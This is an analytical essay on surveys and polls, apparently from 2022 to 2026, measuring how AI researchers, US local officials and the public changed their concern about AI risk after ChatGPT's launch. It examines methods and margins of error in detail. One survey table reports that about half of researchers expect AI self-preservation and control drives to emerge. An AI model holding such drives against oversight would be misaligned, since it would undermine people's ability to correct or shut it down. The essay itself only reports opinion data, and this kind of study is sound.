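| Question in 2023 | Respondents | Median | Gave at least 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming the machines exist | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
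| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| People's inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general, because it is one form of it. Yet its median estimate is twice as high. Naming a cause may make a disaster easier to imagine, but the difference could also be an accident. The share of people giving at least 10% is only four points higher, but that takes it past half, which raises the median to 10%.

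On the question about AI advances in general, the median was 5% and the mean was about 16%. A few high answers can raise the mean well above the median. For example, if nine researchers answer 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 10, 15, 40 and 70%, the median is 5% and the mean is 16%. If the highest answer then drops from 70% to 25%, the mean falls to 11% and the median stays at 5%.

The median better describes a typical researcher. The mean is more useful to someone who doesn't know which researchers to trust and wants to weight them equally, since a few experts who see a grave danger should affect the estimate. But some researchers may give high answers without much conviction. If others say 50% when they know very little, as Hinton does, their uncertainty raises the mean.

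By either measure, the researchers considered disaster unlikely but took the possibility seriously. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of that group still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Few favored a sharp slowdown. Asked seven months after the pause letter what pace of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 5% chose much slower, 30% somewhat slower, and 39% faster.

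The researchers worried more about more familiar dangers. Grace and colleagues listed eleven scenarios, and 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. The figures were 73% for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, and 71% for worsening inequality. Grace and colleagues hadn't asked about these scenarios in 2022, so we don't know whether chatbots changed those answers.

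### How far to trust the numbers

When a preprint of the 2023 results came out in January 2024, headlines said that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised that presentation. Critics have a point, since the questions used the terms "extremely bad" and "disempowerment", which both cover disasters that people survive. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, accepts in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that it isn't clear how much of the probability is for literal extinction.

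She is more confident that worried researchers didn't distort the results by responding more often. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and 95% of people who answered any question in 2023 finished the survey. Researchers who had barely thought about the social effects of superhuman machines also gave a median 5% chance of extinction or something similar. That last result is quite convincing, because people with no interest in a subject are unlikely to take a survey to promote their views on it.

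Her team also looked up public information about 589 people who hadn't responded. Women, researchers in industry, highly cited authors and people in Asia had been less likely to take part. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave a higher median probability of extinction (10%) than those from Europe or North America (5%), so correcting for the lower response rate in Asia would probably raise the overall estimate.

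The wording of the question has a larger effect. Half of the respondents named the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at everything, and their date was 17 years away. The other half estimated the probability for particular years, and their answers implied a date 34 years away. That gap is wider than the change between surveys, but both surveys used both versions, so wording doesn't explain why the date moved. The 70-year gap between the dates for "every task" and "every occupation" is harder to justify, because a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job.

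Wording might distort the risk estimates even more. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and others in which college graduates first read examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. They then gave estimates of existential risk from AI almost a million times lower than those of people who had answered in percentages. Grace replies that researchers who meant one in a million would have entered 0% or 1%, and that this can't explain the many answers above 10%. I think this reply defends the upper half of the answers better than the lower half.

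The additional conferences in the 2023 survey don't seem to make the two samples less comparable, since people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML gave similar answers to everyone else that year. The 2023 sample also wasn't full of newcomers attracted by ChatGPT, because everyone invited had published in 2022, mostly before the launch.

Respondents who gave up partway are a bigger problem. In 2022, 73% of respondents finished the survey, and 559 of the 738 answered the question about outcomes. In the extreme case where everyone whoskipped that question would have given a disaster less than a 10% chance, the share at or above 10% would have been about 36% in 2022, slightly below the 38% in 2023, and the apparent fall in concern would disappear. The true 2022 share is probably between 36% and the reported figure. The surveys give no sign that researchers became more worried about catastrophe,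 but they are weaker evidence that researchers became less worried.

### Newer evidence on researchers

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in June 2026 its website still listed the results as "coming soon". Its latest published figures are from October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's launch, and may be a poor guide to what researchers think now. AI Impacts also mentions a 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues that was 53% larger, but only 4% of the people invited took part.

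*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a smaller survey. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written papers for NeurIPS, and received 111 responses. Field asked respondents whether they agreed with common objections to AI safety, taken from a series of interviews with AI researchers that began in March 2022.

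| Statement | Agree |
| --- | --- |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% |
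| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% |
| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 17% |

Respondents who expected AI to remain a tool also tended to think that the risks were overstated and that people could switch off a badly behaved system. Those who thought of advanced AI as an agent that would acquire drives of its own tended to put more weight on catastrophic risks. This may help explain why ChatGPT changed researchers' forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive more than it changed their fears about it. A chatbot that waits for a question looks like a tool to someone who already thinks of AI that way, however clever its answers are. But Field didn't survey anyone before the launch, so this explanation is only a guess.

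Since 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought the risks were overstated, at least a fifth must have held both views. Someone could consistently hold both by thinking the danger is real but smaller than Hinton suggests.

Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas. Only 21% knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Instrumental convergence is the general form of Hinton's argument about intermediate goals, and it applies to survival as well as control. Nearly half (47%) had a good or fairly good knowledge of the AI alignment problem, which is how to avoid misalignment, and 23% had that level of knowledge of scalable oversight, which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors.

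People who knew AI safety terms were more worried about the risks of AI. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought that we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism about the risks comes from not knowing the research.

Familiarity with AI safety concepts may not explain much of the disagreement about risk. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was only 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Some of that correlation would come from the roughly 9% of respondents who worked on AI safety. People who are already worried also have more reason to read about safety. And many researchers evidently understood the idea without knowing its name, since 51% expected self-preservation drives to emerge.

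Field also gave each participant a short text. Some read an argument for concern, such as a passage by Stuart Russell, while a comparison group read a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions barely changed, and the differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance. If ignorance were the main obstacle to concern, Russell's passage should have raised it. But only 87 people completed this stage, split among four texts, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

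### Local officials in the United States

Officials had less reason than researchers to follow language models before ChatGPT. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 local policymakers in 2022 and a separate sample of 504 in 2023, intended to capture changes within six months of ChatGPT's launch.

Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74%, and the share who took a negative view of AI's long-run effects rose from 35% to 55%. With about 500 people in each sample, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than six points. But the researchers surveyed by AI Impacts did not consider extremely bad outcomes more likely in 2023 than in 2022. The questions were too different for an exact comparison, but it makes sense that people who knew less about AI beforehand would react more strongly.

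In their main analysis, Hatz and colleagues found no significant change in officials' views on specific effects of AI or specific policies. This may be because many officials had picked up a general sense that AI was important and worrying without forming opinions about particular dangers or rules. "Don't know" answers may also have hidden some changes in opinion. When the team replaced those answers with statistical estimates of what the officials would have said, some of the changes became significant.

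The officials' growing pessimism may have been about jobs or false information rather than losing control of AI. They may also have been responding to the Bing conversations, GPT-4 or the pause letter, which all came in the six months after the launch. Because the team questioned different people each time, it couldn't check whether the officials who changed their minds were the ones who had tried a chatbot.

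## Opinion polls that span the launch

A few pollsters happened to ask the public about AI before November 2022 and repeated the questions afterwards. Nearly all of these polls found more unease the second time, as did the survey of local officials. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) notes that comparable long-run data on opinions about AI are rare, because most surveys cover only one point in time. The polls that do exist are not ideally timed, since some "before" surveys took place years too early and two of the most useful took place just after the launch.

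### Unease about AI in daily life

Pew Research Center (2026) has asked American adults six times whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both.

| Field dates | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
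| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concern rose by 14 points in less than eight months and has since stayed within two points of its new level, even though many more people now use chatbots. The share with mixed feelings fell by ten points and the share who were mainly excited fell by five, so most of the newly concerned probably had mixed feelings before.

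The December 2022 survey came two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, so it isn't quite a baseline. But its result was almost the same as in 2021, when Pew used slightly different wording and gave speech and image recognition as examples of AI. Pew also began interviewing some people by telephone after June 2024. This change could have hidden a small shift in opinion in later years, but it can't explain the jump in 2023.

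The question doesn't mention extinction or loss of control, so people who are tired of automated customer service count as concerned, as do people who expect AI to kill everyone.

One poll has a true baseline, a survey of 2,050 Americans that the polling firm Harris ran on 3–7 November 2022 for MITRE, an American research organisation. In that survey, 48% believed AI was safe and secure (MITRE, 2023). MITRE's *Public Trust in AI Technology Declines Amid Release of Consumer AI Tools* (2023) reports that the figure was 39% by mid-July 2023. With samples of about 2,000, chance would rarely produce a change of more than three points. The question was about the AI of the day, so it is an even poorer guide to fears about advanced AI than Pew's.

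The shift also appeared outside the United States. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares a survey of about 1,500 Swiss residents in January and February 2022 with one of a similar number in July and August 2023. Acceptance of AI having a part in decisions fell in four of the seven scenarios presented. Researchers in Melbourne surveyed 17 countries before ChatGPT's release and again around the end of 2024, and found that people had become less trusting of AI and more worried about it (*Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, University of Melbourne, 2025).

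Research!America, a group that promotes medical research, asked Americans in 2020, early 2024, 2025 and 2026 which of two statements was closer to their view. One was that AI has tremendous potential to improve their lives, and the other was that it presents significant risks to their quality of life through lost jobs, lost privacy or abuse of data. The share choosing the risks rose from about 33% in 2020 to 49% in 2026, and the share choosing the potential fell from about 52% to 43%, according to Research!America's *As AI Becomes Mainstream, Public Opinion Shifts* (2026).

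This series is weak evidence about the launch, because more than three years separate the first two surveys. The first date is also in doubt, since the chart puts it in the third quarter of 2020 but the note on sources lists a survey in August 2023 and none in 2020. If the note is right, the whole series began after ChatGPT's launch. The surveys also offered people only everyday risks to choose from.

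### Fear for human existence

In January 2023, 55% of Americans were very or somewhat worried that machines with AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, up from 44% in April 2015. The Monmouth University Poll (2023) reached 805 people by telephone on 26–30 January, before the Bing conversations, GPT-4 and that spring's warnings. The share who were very worried rose from 16% to 25%, and the share not at all worried fell from 27% to 16%.

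Answers to Monmouth's other questions hardly changed. In both years, about 42% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good, and just over 70% expected thinking machines to hurt jobs and the economy. So Americans became more afraid for humanity's existence without becoming more pessimistic about AI in general. One would expect roughly the reverse if chatbots had mainly made people worry about work.

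There are two problems with crediting ChatGPT for the 11-point rise. The surveys were nearly eight years apart, and people could have become worried at any time in between. Also, shortly before the question about human existence, the 2023 interviewers asked several new questions, including whether people had heard of ChatGPT and whether students would cheat with it. These may have made AI seem more powerful. Sampling error is a smaller problem. Monmouth gives a margin of error of 5.7 points for 2023, and if the 2015 survey was about as precise for its size, the margin for the change is nearly eight points, less than the observed 11.

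YouGov has asked people in Britain to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. The share who chose "robots/artificial intelligence" was 5% in 2016, 7% in early 2022 and 17% in 2023 (YouGov, 2023). YouGov published the last figure shortly after the statement on extinction. YouGov (2022) surveyed 1,747 adults. If the 2023 sample was about as large, the ten-point rise has a margin of error of roughly two points.

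More people than a year earlier saw AI as a possible cause of extinction, but it still came far behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (38%) and pandemics (29%). People were also no more likely than before to expect an extinction event in their lifetimes.

Answers to this question can change quickly with the news. In late January 2022, 43% of Britons chose nuclear war. When YouGov asked again soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, 61% did. Heavy news coverage of AI in the spring of 2023 could therefore have produced a ten-point rise even among people who had never used a chatbot.

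YouGov also asked whether the government should make contingency plans for threats from robots and AI. Support rose from 27% in 2016 to about 44% in early 2022 and 64% in 2023. It grew by about three points a year before ChatGPT, and then by about 15 points a year. YouGov's 2022 article had already described the rise up to then as the biggest change since 2016.

The Sentience Institute, a research organisation in New York, surveyed 1,232 Americans in November and December 2021 and a new sample of 1,169 in April and May 2023. This is the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. As Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, report, more people agreed in 2023 that AI may be harmful:

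| AI may be harmful to | 2021 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Future generations of people | 69.2% | 74.7% |
| People in the USA | 64.5% | 70.4% |
| Me personally | 50.7% | 58.7% |

All three rises were statistically significant. The largest was in harm to the respondent personally, which sounds more like a worry about jobs or fraud than about the end of humanity, though the question didn't specify a type of harm. The share who thought that some existing AI was sentient didn't change significantly, despite the stories about LaMDA and Sydney, and was 18.8% in 2023.

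In a supplementary AIMS survey of 1,099 people, from May to July 2023, 47.9% agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction. There is no earlier figure to compare this with. In the same survey, 57.2% agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI, so at least 5% must have agreed with both statements. They may have thought that people could use an AI they control to destroy themselves, but it's more likely that some respondents agreed with whatever they read.

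Combining different polls to fill the gaps between surveys can mislead. Rethink Priorities describes a YouGov poll, taken after the pause letter, in which 46% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. That is lower than Monmouth's 55% in January, but the two pollsters worded their questions differently, so the difference does not establish that fear fell during the months of the Bing conversations, GPT-4 and the letter.

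### What people name without a prompt

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise public awareness of existential risks, asks Americans to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. It counts "AI", "robots" and "computers" as mentions of AI, but not "technology". The question mentions extinction, but respondents have to think of AI themselves.

These are the results in Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, which gives a sample size of 300. The margins of error are calculated from that number:

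| Survey | Named AI | Change | Margin of error for the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2022 | 7% | | |
| April 2023 | 12% | +5 | ±4.7 |
| April 2024 | 15% | +3 | ±5.5 |
| December 2025 | 24% | +9 | ±6.3 |
| Latest in 2026 | 34% | +10 | ±7.2 |

The first rise, which is the one relevant to ChatGPT, amounts to 15 people, from 21 to 36. If a share p of n people give some answer, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n). This is 1.5 points for 7% of 300 and 1.9 points for 12%. The standard error of the difference is √(1.5² + 1.9²), or about 2.4 points, so chance alone would produce a difference within 4.7 points (1.96 standard errors) 95% of the time. The observed rise was 5 points, so the true rise could be from almost nothing to nearly ten points. If two fewer people had written "AI" in April, the change would have been within the range of chance.

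The picture improves a little with the more exact figures from the time. In its original report, the Existential Risk Observatory gave the two shares as 6.9% and 12.3% and the April sample as 350 people. The rise is then 5.4 points, with a margin of 4.5. (The same report calls this growth of 178%, but it's 78%.)

Pew's evidence for a rise is much stronger. It found a 14-point rise between its surveys of December 2022 and August 2023. Pew's 2026 survey of 3,488 people had a margin of error of 1.8 points. If the two earlier surveys had the same margin, the margin for the change between them would be √(1.8² + 1.8²), or 2.5 points. The real margin is probably smaller, because the August survey had 11,201 respondents.

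These margins account only for chance. The Observatory recruits people through Prolific, a website that finds participants for online studies, and they may follow technology more closely than other Americans. The Observatory also has an interest in the result. Asking the same question each time limits how much that interest can affect the trend, but someone still has to decide which answers count. When it reported the 24% figure, the Observatory called the method rough and said that some participants evidently hadn't taken the questions seriously. One reader objected that people may know about the risk from AI but consider three other dangers more likely.

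Other surveys suggest that the Observatory's recent levels are too high for the whole population. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults a nearly identical question and weighted the answers to represent the country. It estimated that 9% would name AI, about half the share who had picked it from YouGov's list the year before. Open questions usually give lower figures than lists. But YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that only 16% of Americans picked AI from a similar list in August 2025, and four months later the Observatory found that 24% named it without a list.

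Part of that gap may be a real rise between August and December, and part may arise because YouGov's respondents picked only about two causes each, whereas the Observatory asked for three. The gap is too large to be due to chance alone, so the type of person who joins Prolific may well explain some of it.

The trend is more believable than the level, and its timing is very different from Pew's. In Pew's polls, general concern jumped in 2023 and then levelled off. The share of people who named AI unprompted as a cause of extinction rose by 8 points up to April 2024 and by 19 points after that. The Observatory suspects that faster progress in AI and the incidents of summer 2026 caused the latest rise. Most of the people who now name AI unprompted weren't doing so in the months after ChatGPT came out.

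### Worry in everyday life

People can say that AI may be harmful but rarely think about it, so Rethink Priorities' question about daily worry is a better measure of how much AI is on their minds. The organisation first asked it in April 2023, so there is no figure from before ChatGPT. Between April and early June, the share answering "not at all" fell from 27% to 24%, and the share answering "a fair amount" rose from 21% to 24%. A randomly chosen June respondent would be more worried than a randomly chosen April respondent 52% of the time, where 50% would mean no change (Rethink Priorities, 2023).

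Worry rose later. A Rethink Priorities survey of about 5,600 people found, on the same measure, a 59% chance that a randomly chosen person from early 2025 would be more worried than one from April 2023. Almost all of that rise had happened by the summer of 2024, since the same comparison between 2024 and 2025 gives only 51%. In 2025, 56% still worried only a little or not at all, down from about 70% in 2023.

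Even this worry may have little to do with extinction. In the April 2023 survey, people who expected AI to do more harm than good were much more likely to worry. That expectation was a better predictor of worry than the belief that AI might cause extinction. Only 4% chose AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 42% for nuclear war.

### What caused the rise in 2023?

ChatGPT's launch, the Bing conversations, GPT-4's release and the warnings from scientists and executives all came within six months, and journalists covered them all. But the polls cover different parts of that period, so their field dates can rule out some explanations for changes in concern.

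| Poll | Surveys compared | Happened in between | Too early or too late to matter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monmouth | April 2015 and 26–30 January 2023 | The launch and ChatGPT's first two months | Bing, GPT-4 and the 2023 warnings |
| MITRE | 3–7 November 2022 and 13–17 July 2023 | The launch, Bing, GPT-4 and the warnings | The LaMDA story |
| Pew | 12–18 December 2022 and 31 July–6 August 2023 | ChatGPT's spread, Bing, GPT-4 and the warnings | The launch itself |
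| Observatory | December 2022 and April 2023 | ChatGPT's spread, Bing, GPT-4 and the pause letter | The launch, Hinton's departure and the extinction statement |
| AIMS | November–December 2021 and April–May 2023 | The launch, Bing, GPT-4 and the pause letter | Probably the extinction statement |
| Rethink Priorities | April and 2–3 June 2023 | Hinton's departure, Altman's testimony and the extinction statement | The launch, Bing, GPT-4 and the pause letter |

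Pew found almost the same level of concern among Americans two weeks after ChatGPT's launch as a year before it, so the launch didn't immediately alarm them. This is weak evidence about the effect of using chatbots or hearing about them for months, because most people hadn't had the chance to do either by mid-December 2022.

The later warnings can't fully explain the rise in concern. Monmouth found a rise before any of them, although it may have begun years earlier. The Observatory's first rise came before Hinton left Google, and AIMS had also recorded more concern by the time of the extinction statement or very soon after. Daily worry barely changed between April and June, when the warnings were most prominent. Warnings may take longer to affect how people feel, or may change opinions without causing daily worry. But if Hinton, Altman and the statement had frightened the public on a large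 scale, Rethink Priorities should have found more than a 52% to 48% split.

The polls don't similarly rule out the pause letter as a cause of the change in concern. The letter came out in late March, and every survey that could have detected its effect would also have detected the effects of Bing and GPT-4.

A general rise in pessimism is easier to rule out. In YouGov's British series, AI was the only possible cause of human extinction that more people chose in 2023 than in February 2022, 15 months earlier. The share choosing nuclear war had jumped to 61% after the invasion of Ukraine, but by 2023 it had fallen back to 55%. If people had simply become more pessimistic, more of them should have chosen other causes too.

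Rising awareness doesn't explain Pew's result either, at least not in the simplest way. The share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI grew by seven points between December 2022 and August 2023, to 33%. But these people were less concerned than those who had heard a little, by 31% to 39% in December. If seven points' worth of people had moved from the second group to the first and adopted its views, overall concern would have fallen by about half a point. It rose because people at both levels of awareness became more concerned, as the figures in Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023) show:

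| Heard about AI | Concerned, December 2022 | Concerned, August 2023 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A lot | 31% | 47% | +16 |
| A little | 39% | 58% | +19 |

These two groups offer the closest comparison in the polls between people with more and less exposure to the events of 2023. If exposure had caused the rise, we might expect a larger change among those who had heard a lot, but the change was slightly smaller. Monmouth also found similar levels of worry about human existence among people who had and hadn't followed AI closely.

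I think this is weak evidence. People who said in August 2023 that they had heard "a little" about AI had probably still heard about ChatGPT, and some people changed groups between the surveys. Age also affects Monmouth's comparison, because younger people had heard more about AI but worried less that it threatened human existence. Without that age difference, people who had followed AI closely might have looked more worried than the rest.

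A proper test would need a comparison group of similar people who had neither used chatbots nor heard about them. Such a group would have been very hard to find by the summer of 2023. A person who had never opened ChatGPT could still have read about it, heard a colleague talk about it or watched Altman on the evening news.

Some experimental evidence suggests that news coverage can make people think of AI as a cause of extinction. In April 2023 the Observatory asked its question, showed each participant an article or video about the risk, and then asked again. Depending on the item, about 30% to 52% of participants gave AI more prominence the second time. But the study had no control group, and participants could have guessed from the item what answer the researchers hoped for. In the Dutch panel, where people came across news in their everyday lives, the tone of the coverage they had probably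 seen didn't predict their opinion of ChatGPT.

Two surveys, one in December and one in August, can't show when or how quickly concern rose in between. Weekly answers to Pew's question from November 2022 onwards could have shown whether concern jumped after the Bing conversations, jumped after the pause letter, or rose gradually as more people tried chatbots. *Support for AI Development* (2024) makes the same criticism of AI polling in general, arguing that polls are too infrequent to show the effects of particular events. Its own weekly survey of Americans ran for 82 weeks, and average support for developing AI never fell below the midpoint of the scale.

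Even weekly data wouldn't cleanly separate the effects of chatbots from those of warnings about AI, because the two depended on each other. ChatGPT helped persuade Bengio to sign the pause letter, and the letter probably got more coverage because readers knew ChatGPT. In an invented example, suppose the warnings alone would have raised concern by 3 points and chatbots alone by 5, but together they raised it by 14. Removing chatbots would then lower the rise by 11 points, and removing the warnings would lower it by 9. Those effects add up to 20 points, more than the whole rise, so there is no single answer to what share ChatGPT caused.

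## From 2024 to early 2026: many more users, little change in concern

General concern about AI, as Pew Research Center measures it, was no higher in June 2026 than in August 2023, although many more Americans had used chatbots by then. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of American adults who had used ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 23% in 2024, 34% in 2025 and 44% in February 2026. The share using chatbots of any kind rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, and about a quarter of adults now use one every day. If access to chatbots makes people more concerned about AI, concern should have risen a great deal over this period.

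The size of the last increase in use is uncertain because Pew changed its question. Until 2025 it asked people who had heard of ChatGPT whether they had ever used it, and in 2026 it asked about several chatbots together. But the share who had used ChatGPT nearly doubled between 2023 and 2025 under the old wording, and concern didn't rise in those years either.

### What a flat trend can rule out

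Concern rose 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023, when 18% of people had used ChatGPT. The share who had used it then grew by 26 points, but concern did not rise further. If people's own use had caused the whole first rise, the later growth in use should have added about 20 points more.

Personal use could not have explained the whole rise. In December 2022, 38% of Americans were already mainly concerned. If the 18% who had used ChatGPT started out like everyone else and all of them became concerned, the national figure would have risen by the other 62% of those 18 points, or about 11 points. With a realistic number of users becoming concerned, the rise would have been much smaller. Most of the people who became concerned in 2023 had probably never used ChatGPT.

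The trend can't reliably show smaller effects. If trying ChatGPT made an extra 10 in every 100 users concerned, a 26-point rise in the share of people who had tried it would raise national concern by 2.6 points, which is about the margin of error for a change between two Pew surveys. A reassuring effect of that size would be just as hard to detect. Other events could also have hidden either effect by pushing concern in the opposite direction.

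### The Bentley-Gallup surveys

Answers in a second series of surveys did change, in both directions. Bentley University and Gallup ask Americans whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each. The table combines results from Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) with earlier figures from the *Bentley-Gallup Business in Society Survey* (2025).

| | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
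| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI does more harm than good | 40% | 31% | 39% |
| The same, ages 18–29 | 30% | 36% | 47% |
| Trust businesses some or a lot to use AI responsibly | 21% | 31% | 27% |
| AI will reduce the number of US jobs | 75% | 73% | 79% |

The share of people who thought AI did more harm than good fell for two years, then rose, and ended up almost where it began. Few people became enthusiastic about AI. In 2025, 57% thought it did equal amounts of harm and good, and in 2026 only 9% thought it did more good.

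The overall figure combines two quite different trends. If adults under 30 make up about a fifth of the population, the share of older adults who saw more harm than good must have fallen by about 13 points up to 2025 and then risen by about 7. Among adults under 30, the share fell only slightly, to 27% in 2024, and then rose by 20 points in two years.

Pew and Gallup ask different enough questions that both series could be right. Someone who comes to think that AI does as much good as harm may still feel more concerned than excited about it. Both series show that Americans were about as uneasy in 2026 as in 2023, when far fewer had used a chatbot.

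### Do the heaviest users worry most?

People disagree about how using chatbots should affect concern. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may find it helpful but rather fallible, and stop thinking of it as dangerous. Someone else may realise how capable it is and start to worry, as Bengio did. Or drafting emails with a chatbot may teach people nothing about whether a much more advanced system could escape human control, in which case use and concern would be unrelated.

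One might hope to settle this by comparing people who use chatbots a lot with people who don't. Age groups differ greatly in their use, as Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*, show:

| | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Used chatbots, 2024 | 55% | 41% | 25% | 12% |
| Use chatbots, 2026 | 66% | 61% | 42% | 23% |
| Use them daily, 2026 | 31% | 34% | 19% | 7% |
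| Expect AI to harm society over 20 years | 48% | 39% | 38% | 35% |
| Not sure about its effect on society | 8% | 12% | 12% | 21% |

Differences between age groups only partly support the idea that using chatbots alarms people. Adults under 30 are the most likely to use chatbots and the most likely to expect harm to society. But people aged 30 to 49 use chatbots nearly as much, and slightly more of them do so daily, yet they are no more pessimistic than people aged 50 to 64, who use them far less. People over 65 are less likely to expect harm, largely because more of them are unsure. Among people who gave an opinion, about 44% of those over 65 expected harm, the same as in the two middle groups, compared with 52% of adults under 30.

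The pattern by age has also reversed. In 2023, Gallup found that 30% of young adults thought AI did more harm than good, compared with 40% of Americans overall. By 2026, 47% of young adults thought so, compared with 39% overall. Young adults were already much more likely than other adults to use chatbots by 2024, and probably in 2023 too. Comparing age groups would therefore have suggested in 2023 that chatbots reassure people and in 2026 that they frighten them.

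Something other than use seems to have changed young people's feelings about AI. Gallup's *Gen Z's AI Adoption Steady, but Skepticism Climbs* reports that 51% of Americans aged 14 to 29 used generative AI at least weekly, the same as a year earlier. Over that year, the share who said AI made them excited fell from 36% to 22%, the share who felt hopeful fell from 27% to 18%, and the share who felt angry rose from 22% to 31%, according to Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026). The share who felt anxious stayed at about four in ten, according to the Walton Family Foundation (2026), which paid for the survey.

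Zach Hrynowski, a researcher at Gallup, suggested to Axios that the anger may come from worse prospects for entry-level workers, since the oldest members of this generation were the angriest. The Bentley-Gallup results fit that explanation. The share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a year. Neither survey covered young people's fear of losing control of AI, so we can't tell from these results whether that fear grew too. Route Fifty's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the interviews ended on 4 March 2026, so later events can't have caused the change.

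### Why comparing users with non-users misleads

Comparing individuals gives a different answer from comparing age groups. Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025 for *Large Language Models in the UK* and found that people who used chatbots at least weekly were less likely to be worried about the risks of chatbots. After allowing for age, sex, education and politics, the odds that a regular user was worried were 0.35 times those of anyone else. About 70% of the whole sample were worried and roughly two thirds were regular users, so this ratio implies that roughly 63% of regular users and 83% of the rest were worried.

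Younger people in the same survey were more worried than older people, even though younger people use chatbots more. This can be true even if users in each age group worry less than non-users. In an invented example, 80 of 100 younger people use chatbots, and 60% of users and 80% of non-users are worried, which makes 64 worried people. Of 100 older people, 40 use chatbots, and 40% of users and 60% of non-users are worried, which makes 52.

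Even comparing individuals can't show that using chatbots reassures people, because people choose whether to use them. About half of American adults never use a chatbot, and Pew Research Center (2026) reports that these non-users mostly don't feel they are missing out. People who distrust AI may avoid chatbots, which would make users look less worried than non-users even if chatbot use had no effect.

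A third factor can also influence both chatbot use and views of AI. *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, a study of Americans' attitudes, found more favourable views among people who were comfortable with technology, more agreeable and less lonely. Comfort with technology, at least, probably also makes people more willing to try a chatbot. A person's job can instead increase both use and worry. The Phoenix Center, a think tank in Washington, compared workers who used AI heavily with those who used it lightly and concluded that familiarity "does not breed comfort" about the risk to their jobs. But the people who use AI most at work may have the jobs that AI does best, and would then have good reason to worry whether or not they used it.

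A panel survey would solve part of this problem by showing whether people's opinions change after they start using a chatbot. The 2023 Dutch panel came close. Dubèl and colleagues asked whether people had only heard of ChatGPT, had tried it or used it regularly, but combined these answers into one category in their analysis of awareness. Even a panel can't entirely rule out that people start using chatbots because they have begun to feel better about AI. Researchers can rule that out only by choosing at random who uses a chatbot.

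### Two experiments

Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia did this in July 2023 with 1,041 working-age British adults (*Rage Against the Machine?*, 2024). All had ChatGPT accounts, although 23% never used them and only 30% used ChatGPT weekly. The researchers asked 504 people to do three tasks with ChatGPT and 537 to do them without it. The tasks were to improve an email about a dispute at work, judge which of two opposing texts was more persuasive, and answer questions about a difficult passage. The survey took about 28 minutes, and the top tenth of each group earned a bonus.

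The team had preregistered a prediction that people who used ChatGPT would become more negative about AI and more afraid of losing their jobs. Instead, they were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as beneficial to themselves and in general. They were also 7 to 10 points less likely to agree that AI poses a serious threat to humanity or that the government should limit some uses of it. Their fear of losing their jobs didn't change on average.

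This is the best available evidence that using a chatbot affects concern about humanity's future, and it suggests that use reduces that concern. If about half of the participants agreed with a statement, chance alone could produce a difference of around six percentage points between groups of this size, so the true effect could be very small or nearly twice the observed one.

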